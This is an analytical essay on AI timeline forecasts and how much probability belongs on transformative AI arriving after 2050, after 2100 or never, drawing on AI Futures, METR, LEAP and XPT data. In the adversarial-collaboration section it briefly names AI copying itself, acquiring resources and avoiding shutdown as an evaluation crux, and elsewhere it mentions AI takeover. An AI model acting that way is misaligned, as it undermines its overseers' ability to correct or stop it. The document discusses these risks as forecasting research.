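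Their dates moved earlier three times during 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added two ways to estimate the distance to an automated coder, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. The dates changed little. The model gave nearly a 90% chance of an automated coder by January 2035, but Halstead thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 80%. His figure leaves a 20% chance that a milestone well short of transformative AI won't have been reached by then.

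The larger change came on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic's faster progress. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

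Removing the simulations that don't fit also removes much of the tail. It would be surprising for AI to speed up research this much already if it still needed another eight powers of ten of effective compute. Suppose that a 1.7-fold speed-up is five times as likely in worlds where AI arrives by 2050 as in worlds where it arrives later. A forecaster who previously gave late arrival a 20% chance should lower it to about 5%, and one who gave it 6% should lower it to just over 1%. The factor of five is invented, but it suggests that the model's probability of arrival after 2050 would now be somewhere between 1% and 5%.

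Figures that low call for caution for two reasons. First, METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, and a true value near 1.3 would justify a much smaller change. Second, a model that gives less than a 4% chance to something that then happens may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues have several possible explanations but no firm conclusion. The model predicted slower progress than occurred this time, but its next error could be in the other direction.

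### How conditional forecasts thin the tail

The AI Futures forecasts also leave out some ways AI could arrive late. Before August 2026, the forecasters had not made clear whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. They then decided to assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

A planner has to add the chance of a slowdown back in, as with the AI Impacts survey's condition about disruption, but here AI could still arrive by 2050 despite a slowdown. Suppose the chance of arrival after 2050 is 5% without a slowdown and 25% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance of arrival after 2050 is then 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 25%, or 11%, which is more than twice the 5% that assumes no slowdown. Someone deciding whether to fund a project that would produce its benefits in 2055 needs the overall figure.

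A short pause makes little difference to the chance of arrival after 2050 if AI is close. A pause would have to last more than twenty years to push arrival from 2028 past 2050, but only six years to push it there from 2045. A lasting limit on the pace of progress can have a larger effect. In the invented example, if governments held growth in effective compute to 0.15 powers of ten a year from the end of 2026, a gap of 5 powers of ten would close in 2060 instead of 2038.

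The forecasters take the possibility of a slowdown seriously. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Mowshowitz notes that timelines will lengthen if AI companies or governments jointly limit the pace. The earlier people expect dangerous AI to arrive, the more reason they have to support such limits, so evidence that shortens timelines conditional on no slowdown may also make a slowdown more likely.

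Taken literally, the condition "as fast as is technically feasible" excludes a collapse in investment or a war that cuts off the supply of chips, while the November condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", does not. Metaculus forecasters have to allow for all of these possibilities, and the factors listed on the Metaculus question page include a loss of funding, strong US regulation and a war over Taiwan. This may partly explain why their tail is thicker than the 1% to 5% estimated for the AI Futures forecasters.

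### Forecasters with longer tails

Ord's forecast has a much thicker tail than the AI Futures forecasts. His Forethought essay gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, which implies a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives in about 2126 or later. A smooth curve through those dates puts roughly 30% after 2050. Some of the difference is due to the milestone, since transforming the world requires more than replacing one company's programmers.

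Ord's main argument for such a broad distribution is that well-informed people still disagree, and nobody should be confident of seeing the matter more clearly than all the others. A new estimate of Anthropic's progress should therefore change Ord's forecast more if it persuades people who expected AI to arrive late. If they remain unconvinced for good reasons, the tail should stay fairly thick.

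One of those people is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Ord gives Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work as 2045, which would probably leave around a 40% chance that it happens after 2050. This milestone excludes physical work, so Erdil could reasonably give a later date for AI transforming the whole economy.

Erdil was already unusual by spring 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared 15 individuals and groups with similar enough definitions of AGI, and Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu came last in the list. Everyone who updated their forecast between January and April moved it earlier. Others did the same because of the November news. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person, but now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

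Forecasts will not necessarily keep moving earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus community and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all moved their dates later. FutureSearch also points out that good forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will update next. If they expect next month's evidence to move their dates earlier, they should move them now. A forecaster who has already done so has no reason to shrink the tail further just because it shrank during 2026.

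## How likely is it that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never?

The chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never is probably between 3% and 15%. Published forecasts range more widely. LEAP's experts left a 20% chance of AGI arriving in 2100 or later, Ord's forecast implies somewhat more than 10%, and Metaculus forecasters gave less than 2% to dates after 2199.

These numbers are easier to judge if we consider what could keep AI from transforming the world before 2100. Researchers might meet a technical problem that nobody solves, or run short of computing power, energy or money. A catastrophe might end AI development, or governments might ban it and keep the ban in place. Capable AI might also spread so slowly that the world never changes much. Progress during 2026 made a lasting technical barrier much less likely, and probably made a ban more likely.

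### A technology that stalls

In early 2025, most respondents to the survey of AAAI members doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, which was then a reasonable basis for a long tail. Since then, AI has improved quickly at the kind of reasoning that many sceptics thought it lacked. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The AAAI respondents may still be right about pure scaling, because developers have added new training methods and not only computing power, but their answer is now little help in predicting dates.

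Delaying transformative AI until 2100 would also take much more than a flaw in today's systems. Sarma and colleagues describe a particularly strong version of the technical objection, in which current architectures can neither reach AGI nor invent the architectures that would. People would then have to find the missing idea themselves, which could take a long time. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail. But a delay until 2100 would require researchers to keep failing for 74 years while their computers improved and their AI assistants proved famous theorems.

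Few well-informed sceptics now predict that transformative AI will arrive after 2100 or never. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Sceptics of this kind accept that AI is improving rapidly and do not assume that human abilities depend on anything a machine could not copy. They doubt that AI will automate its own development, become superintelligent and transform the world within a few years. One reason is that such upheavals are rare, so a forecast of the largest and fastest one in history needs very strong evidence.

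Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics' arguments but thinks that none is decisive, and that even the strongest cast doubt only on the speed and scale of change, not its direction. If so, a reader persuaded by them should move probability from 2030 to 2045 or 2070, and only a little of it past 2100. The argument that such changes are rare also weakens over longer periods. It would be surprising if the biggest change in history fell within any given four years, but much less surprising if it fell within the next 74, given how far computing has come in the last 74.

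Older philosophical criticism of self-improving AI has a similar limit. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that hardware had improved because people put ever more effort into designing it, while AI systems had progressed much more slowly. A later reply, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly produce changes that matter for safety. Even if Thorstad is right and there is no intelligence explosion, ordinary research has most of a century to produce transformative AI before 2100.

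Shortages of computing power, energy or money could slow progress. Sarma and colleagues also cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of good human-written public text between 2026 and 2032. But a shortage would have to be extreme to delay transformative AI until 2100. In the invented compute model used earlier, developers gain 4.2 powers of ten of effective compute by the end of 2032 and 0.15 more each year after that. By the end of 2100 they have gained 14.4, well above the example's largest gap of 9.

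If later growth were only 0.05 powers of ten (about 12%) a year, total growth by 2100 would be 7.6 powers of ten. If every gap from 1 to 9 powers of ten were equally likely, about 18% of the probability would then fall after 2100. But growth that slow for 68 years would mean that chips, power supply and software all barely improved, and that nobody wanted to spend much more on a technology that already earned money.

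Even Ege Erdil, a leading forecaster of slow AI progress, now expects full automation well before 2100. His median is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

### Capable AI in a world that barely changes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them happen on different timescales. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine and criminal justice. They therefore expect the economic and social transformation to take decades, as it did with electricity.

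Self-improving AI would not necessarily change this. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. If an AI designs a drug in an afternoon, for example, patients still have to take it for months before anyone knows whether it works.

Software offers some recent evidence for their view. Narayanan writes that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies, yet these companies still need engineers, release software only moderately faster, and have not clearly improved it for users. He expects AI to take over the tasks people can specify and people to keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to specify. People would then remain a bottleneck, however capable AI became.

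The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest adopters set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at the most cautious. For example, hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The AI Futures Project thinks AI can transform the world through just three early adopters: AI companies, governments and armed forces. It accepts that factories will take longer, because someone has to build robots and refit the buildings. But it sees no reason AI must always learn slowly from real-world experience, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months.

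This reply shows that use can spread quickly, but doctors can check treatment plans with ChatGPT without transforming medicine. The software evidence does show a large change, but it covers only the first year or so, and extrapolating from it to 2060 would be a mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict that transformative AI will never arrive. They describe what they see as the median outcome, give no probabilities, and say they are not claiming that progress will stop. A transformation that takes several decades can still finish before 2100. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan foresees AI to which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions, which sounds a lot like AGI.

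The normal-technology view could still imply a very late date if change is so gradual that crossing the threshold takes generations. If AI makes technological progress 1% faster each year, starting at the end of 2026, the pace of progress doubles in 2096, which meets one of Ord's markers for transformative AI. At 0.5% a year, it doubles in 2165. People living through either future would probably consider AI a great success.

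Late dates are even more likely under a stricter definition of transformative AI. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. But he also gives a 25% chance that more than 50 years will then pass before AI could advance technology by a century in a single year if it had its own labs and factories.

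Alexander expects ordinary adoption to cause much less delay, with an even chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work within ten years of being able to do 90% of it. Almost all the probability of a longer wait comes from regulation. A delay until 2100 would be hard to distinguish from a ban, because every large economy would have to keep strict rules for generations, even though any country that relaxed them could gain an advantage.

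### Bans and catastrophes

Governments have more reason to stop AI as it becomes more capable. In the November debate that Patel hosted, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about how soon superintelligence would come but agreed that the world needs a serious plan for it, and that antagonising China makes little sense if a global treaty will be necessary. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, called it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable, according to IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026). Even Narayanan, who doesn't think an intelligence explosion is close, considers fully automated self-improvement a good target for regulation.

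All of this is still under discussion. Alexander gives only a 15% chance that talks between the US and China, if they started now, would produce a well-designed pause, and a 40% chance of an agreement at some time before people could no longer stop AI. Some of those pauses would begin after AI had become transformative, so they would not delay its arrival.

Alexander thinks a good pause could delay transformative AI by 20 to 50 years. A 50-year pause that began in 2030 would end in 2080. Pause agreements could therefore add a lot to the chance of arrival after 2050 but very little to the chance of arrival after 2100.

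A ban that lasts until 2100 would have to become stricter over time, because forbidden systems would become cheaper to build. If training a dangerous system costs $10 billion in 2030 and the cost halves every two years, training one would cost about $10 million by 2050, which a small company could afford, and about 30 cents by 2100. Governments would have to limit chips and research as well as large training runs. Partly for this reason, Alexander is more optimistic about an agreed slowdown than about a complete stop.

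Some prohibitions do last. Scientists have been able to clone mammals from adult cells since 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. But few people want a human clone, whereas almost every company and army wants better AI.

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also end AI development. An AI takeover would not count, because AI would already have transformed the world, but a pandemic created with the help of today's AI would. Alexander estimates, with figures he admits are invented, that during a 30-year pause humanity would have a 5% chance each of destroying itself through biological weapons, nuclear weapons and social decline. Together, these risks come to roughly 0.5% a year, or about 5% over a ten-year wait for AI and about a third over the 74 years to 2100. Catastrophe therefore matters most if something else has already delayed AI.

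Many people would consider those rates too high for events that destroy humanity. Smaller disasters are more likely, but survivors would probably resume AI research before 2100. Recent AI progress shortens the expected wait, which leaves less time for a catastrophe to come first, but it may also make each year more dangerous. Williams notes that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software during 2026.

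### Why "never" needs its own probability

The far end of a fitted forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2036 and 75% by the end of 2050. All four curves below fit both answers exactly, and the first three are standard formulas for waiting times.

| Curve | Chance of arrival after 2100 or never | Chance of never |
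|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 3% | 0% |
| Log-normal | 6% | 0% |
| Log-logistic | 8% | 0% |
| 15% reserved for "never", Weibull for the rest | 15% | 15% |

The forecaster has given no information that would help choose between them. The first three also rule out "never" by assumption, because their formulas make the chance of arrival approach 100% over time.

It is better to ask for the probability of "never" first, and then for dates on the assumption that AI does arrive. If p is the probability of "never" and S₀(t) is the survival probability assuming eventual arrival, then

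S(t) = p + (1 − p) × S₀(t)

Some question formats don't let forecasters answer "never". AI Impacts asks for the year by which arrival is 90% likely, but anyone who gives "never" a 15% chance has no such year, because their probability of arrival never rises above 85%. Manifold's scale ended in 2100 and had no option for "never" either. LEAP avoids this problem by asking separately about arrival before 2100, but the remaining 20% still combines later arrival, such as in 2130, with no arrival at all. Donors whose projects will finish this century can usually ignore that difference.

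### Adding up the routes

The law of total probability provides a way to combine the routes. Divide the possible futures into cases that do not overlap and that cover everything. For each case, multiply its probability by the chance that AI arrives after 2100 or never in that case, then add the results:

P(after 2100 or never) = Σ P(case) × P(after 2100 or never, given the case)

The example below counts each future once, under the first obstacle that delays transformative AI by at least ten years. All the numbers are invented.

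| First major obstacle | Chance of this case | Chance of arrival after 2100 or never, in this case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical barrier | 8% | 15% | 1.2% |
| Shortage of compute, energy or money | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Catastrophe | 4% | 60% | 2.4% |
| Ban or international limit | 20% | 15% | 3.0% |
| Slow adoption | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| None | 50% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 8.0% |

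A future in which governments ban advanced AI in 2031 and a nuclear war follows in 2060 belongs only in the row for bans, and the 15% in that row has to allow for such wars. If bans lasted about 30 years and Alexander's rates of catastrophe were right, about 15% of the futures in that row would include a later catastrophe, which is 3% of all futures. Including them under catastrophe as well would count them twice. That would raise the catastrophe row from 4% to 7% and the total from 8% to 9.8%, and the chances of the cases would add up to 103%.

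The example also helps show how much recent AI progress should change the total. If a forecaster decides there will be no technical barrier and moves that 8% to "none", the total falls only from 8% to 6.8%. If bans are twice as likely to last until 2100, the total rises to 11%. So a person can be very impressed by AI and still assign a noticeable probability to transformative AI arriving after 2100 or never.

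Other reasonable inputs could lower the total to about 3% or raise it to about 15%. To reach LEAP's 20%, a forecaster would probably have to think that a ban could last for generations, think that catastrophe is quite likely, or define "transformative" unusually strictly.

### What each route means for a donor

The research programme on a brain disease, due to deliver a treatment in 2055, is worth very different amounts in these futures. Under a ban, the patients, hospitals and scientists are still there, so the treatment keeps most of its value, although the AI systems that remain legal may help other scientists find it sooner. After a catastrophe, there may be no patients, or no factory able to make the drug.

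Counting every late-arrival future at full value therefore overstates the case for slow projects. In the example, 2.4 of the 8 percentage points come from catastrophe. If the treatment is worthless in those futures, only 5.6 points remain, and a donor who used all 8 would overestimate this part of the programme's value by about 43%. The same correction applies to S(2055), since some futures without transformative AI in 2055 also lack a functioning society.

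Catastrophe affects other causes differently. Money for pandemic preparedness does most of its good by making catastrophe less likely, and work on emergency food supplies could become more valuable after a disaster.

Slow adoption of AI would also weaken the case for the brain research programme. AI might find the treatment by 2040, but trials, approval and staff training could then take 15 years. The programme's own discovery would add little, even though transformative AI had not arrived, while money spent on faster trials could help many patients. If AI progress itself stalls, the research programme is a much better investment, because human scientists would still have discoveries to make.

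Donors would also learn of a treaty delaying AI sooner than they would recognise a technical barrier. A treaty is public, so a foundation could move money into slower projects soon after governments sign one. It might take a decade or more to tell a technical barrier from a temporary lull, and by then it would be too late to start a programme that needed to finish in 2055.

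## Why did superforecasters expect AI later than AI experts did, and do they still?

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave about an 80% chance that AGI would arrive after 2050 or never, while AI experts gave 54%. By spring 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. Both groups in the tournament had underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters more than experts.

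### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. Both groups estimated the chances of human extinction and other catastrophes, and answered dozens of shorter-term questions.

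Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, so that each side had to answer the other's arguments. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy 2023) reports that most participants spent dozens of hours on this process.

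In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director explained the participants' incentives. The organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accurate short-run forecasts. They also paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. Because a bonus due in 2100 would motivate nobody, participants also had to predict how superforecasters and experts would answer the long-run questions about existential risk.

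One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The median answers come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and the last column is derived from them.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | After 2050 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| AI experts (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% | 54% |
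| All experts (12 to 15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 54.5% |

Five people is a tiny sample, but the larger group of experts gave nearly the same answers for 2050 and 2100. Their answers for 2030 were much closer to those of the superforecasters. The main disagreement was about the decades in between.

In another question, participants predicted when an "advanced AI" would arrive that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve coding problems and quickly learn an old Atari game. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among AI experts. The superforecasters also gave a 5% chance that it would arrive after 2120.

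### How much was the wording?

After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered a follow-up survey. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070 and AI experts gave it 20%, a gap of only seven points. Both groups gave a higher chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists.

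Both groups gave inconsistent forecasts of economic growth. The AI experts gave a 15% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 5% chance that it would do so by 2100. The chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070, so some of the experts must have contradicted themselves. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. Neither group seems to have had a settled view of the late part of its timeline.

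The wording of the tournament questions could also make forecasts later for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Forecasters had to guess what would convince Bostrom, and one team wondered whether anybody would bother to test a powerful system on an Atari game. Someone who reads such a question literally will give a later date than someone who treats it as shorthand for AGI. Superforecasters built their records on questions with strict rules, so they may have read these more literally, though nobody tested this. It would explain only part of the gap, because the groups also disagreed about economic growth, which left less room for interpretation.

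### Base rates and knowledge of AI

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable cases. One XPT team traced its disagreement over dates to which period of AI history its members relied on. Those who forecast early dates extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those who forecast late dates looked back over about 75 years of AI research and its many failed predictions.

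The two groups agreed where there was a clear historical rate. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. They disagreed sharply about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, which would be unprecedented in modern times. Superforecasters gave this a less than 3% chance, while AI experts gave it 25%. The groups differed less on what AI itself would be able to do. Superforecasters expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, and experts by 2038.

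Superforecasters may also have known less about AI. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers also underestimated it at first, but they seem to have learned something from that surprise that the superforecasters missed. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

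### Who joined the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited experts partly through its own professional networks, and Karger calls the result a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report that a reader quoted in a comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI, and people who worry about it tend to expect it soon. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

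Selection could also have worked in the other direction. Karger points out that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers. If others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than most superforecasters.

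The 2022 AI Impacts survey allows a rough comparison with the wider field. Its combined date for HLMI, a harder milestone than the tournament's advanced AI, was 2060. The XPT's experts therefore probably expected AI earlier than the field as a whole, so comparing the superforecasters only with them exaggerates how unusual the superforecasters were. But a superforecaster who expected the easier milestone in 2060 would presumably have put HLMI later, so the selection of experts doesn't explain the whole gap.

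### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people discuss AI risk at length in a project called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The discussion should have changed the superforecasters' minds if they expected AI late because they had not heard the best arguments. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, whom staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community had recommended. The two sides worked together to find the sources of their disagreement, an approach known as adversarial collaboration.

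The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

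The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an evaluation organisation such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so most of the disagreement did not come from different expectations about the next few years.

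The two groups also had similar expectations about human-level AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Some sceptics thought that a long tail of tasks would still need people, or that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm. More generally, the sceptics assumed that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps.

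The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so their answers probably overstate the difference between typical experts and superforecasters. The answers still matter for measuring the right tail, because a sceptic in this project had a thin right tail for capable AI and an enormous one for AI that takes over running the world. Transformative AI lies somewhere between those two events.

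Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the XPT changed so few minds because people look for evidence that confirms their views when results are unlikely to embarrass them soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The same lack of feedback could let a sceptic keep forecasting a late date for decades.

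### What happened by 2025

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

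| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

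The experts did better on all four. If the results were independent, the first four ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But they are far from independent, since all four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected. Treating them as little more than one result is safer, and favours the experts by perhaps 3 to 1.

If a reader trusted the two groups equally in 2022, the 3 to 1 ratio would raise the experts' share of that trust to three quarters. Averaging the groups' answers to the Bostrom question with these weights lowers the chance of arrival after 2050 modestly, from 67% to 60%. But the experts had also thought each result unlikely, so the scores are better evidence that both groups expected AI too late than that the experts had the right date.

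Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, because superforecasters did better on topics other than AI. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but superforecasters less so. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50, and the real price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, superforecasters forecast 0.32 million tonnes a year and experts 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters tended to expect little change, which made them less accurate on AI benchmarks but more accurate on physical technology that has to be built and paid for.

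Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Years of forecasting practice or work in a field added little accuracy on these questions.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of existential risk by 2100 were also all close to zero. The institute did not make this comparison for AI timelines, but there is little reason to expect a different result for forecasts of dates in the 2060s. Before the results were in, Karger had predicted that they would be unclear, partly because people who disagreed strongly about risk had made similar short-run forecasts.

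The Bostrom question resolves in 2030. If Bostrom affirms AGI by then, the experts will have given that outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did (9% against 1%). If he does not, the superforecasters will have been only slightly more accurate (99% against 91%), which would do very little to restore confidence in their late dates.

### The reversal in 2026

By spring 2026, in Wave 8 of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, superforecasters had come to expect AGI sooner than experts did. Both groups thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecast was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

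For superforecasters, this means about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, which leaves a little under 60% for arrival after 2050 or never, down from almost 80% in 2022. The chance of arrival after 2100 or never fell much less, from 25% to 20%, so most of the drop was in the chance of arrival between 2050 and 2100.

The XPT's AI experts gave a 46% chance of AGI by 2050, and LEAP's experts, after nearly four years of rapid progress, gave about 40%. AI experts probably didn't become more sceptical during those years. The lower figure may instead reflect LEAP's expert panel, which extends well beyond AI specialists, and its demanding definition of AGI. So the gap between superforecasters and experts closed partly because superforecasters expected AI sooner and partly because the institute was asking a different group of experts. This also supports the suspicion that the 2022 experts were an unusually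 AI-focused group.

Superforecasters did change their minds, though. Among panelists who answered both Wave 1 and Wave 8, superforecasters' average expectation of AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.39 levels on the Technological Richter Scale, about twice the experts' rise. The most common view among superforecasters moved from "technology of the decade", like credit cards, in summer 2025 to "technology of the century", like electricity, nine months later. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had said that real demonstrations would persuade them where theory did not, and superforecasters seem to have behaved that way since.

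Superforecasters also expected a nearer milestone sooner than experts did, with AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028 rather than 2030. In an earlier wave, superforecasters again said 2028 and experts 2030 for AI beating a superforecaster benchmark called ForecastBench. However, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many respondents expected an early win to mean little, because developers get repeated attempts at a fixed human score from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that interpretation because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but it quotes respondents' reasons.

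Three years is a small difference between two medians more than twenty years away, and superforecasters still expected slightly less impact by 2040 than experts (7.89 against 8.06). They may have kept their belief that the world changes slowly while giving up some of their doubts about what AI will be able to do.

### What weight the old tail deserves

The 80% figure from 2022 deserves very little weight as a forecast of AGI. Participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and superforecasters as a group have since moved about 20 points of that probability to earlier dates. Averaging the old forecast with the new one gives weight to a view that most of its holders have probably abandoned. Even the newer figure of just under 60% predates the faster progress METR reported in the autumn.

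The caution behind the old forecast has held up better. No result so far contradicts the superforecasters' doubts about explosive economic growth, and their record on hydrogen and carbon capture is a reason to give their views weight when a forecast depends on factories, power lines and permits. They gave a roughly 97% chance that annual world economic growth would never exceed 15% this century. That forecast is relevant to the value of a new port, which depends on how quickly the surrounding economy changes. It is much less relevant to the programme to treat a brain disease by 2055, because AI could find the treatment first even if the world economy were growing at 4% a year.

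The choice of forecasters can also determine what a funder should do. Clancy asked whether faster science is worth the dangerous technologies it might produce, and the answer depended heavily on whether the risk estimates came from the XPT's superforecasters or its experts. Karger advises running the calculation with both sets of numbers and being less confident if the conclusion changes. For AI timelines, LEAP's two groups are now too similar for this to be much of a test. A funder would learn more by comparing the LEAP groups' tail of nearly 60% with the AI safety leaders' tail, which may be as low as 5%.

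## Do past failed predictions of human-level AI justify a fat right tail?

Failed predictions are a good reason to distrust precise dates, but they are weak evidence that human-level AI will arrive after 2050. Several founders of the field expected it within a few decades, and it didn't come. A simple rule that uses only this run of failures gives a 75% chance of arrival after 2050 or never. Most of that probability disappears once a forecaster also considers what AI can now do. Recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate how fast AI's abilities would improve, and one milestone came decades before the typical researcher expected it.

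### The famous failures

| Who | Year | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer | 1960 or 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 or 1985 |
| I. J. Good, mathematician | 1965 | Better than even odds of a machine that far surpasses any person intellectually | 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer | 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1997 |
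| Minsky, as quoted in *Life* magazine | 1970 | A machine has the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 |
| Hans Moravec, roboticist | 1988 | Computers have humanlike abilities | About 2010 |

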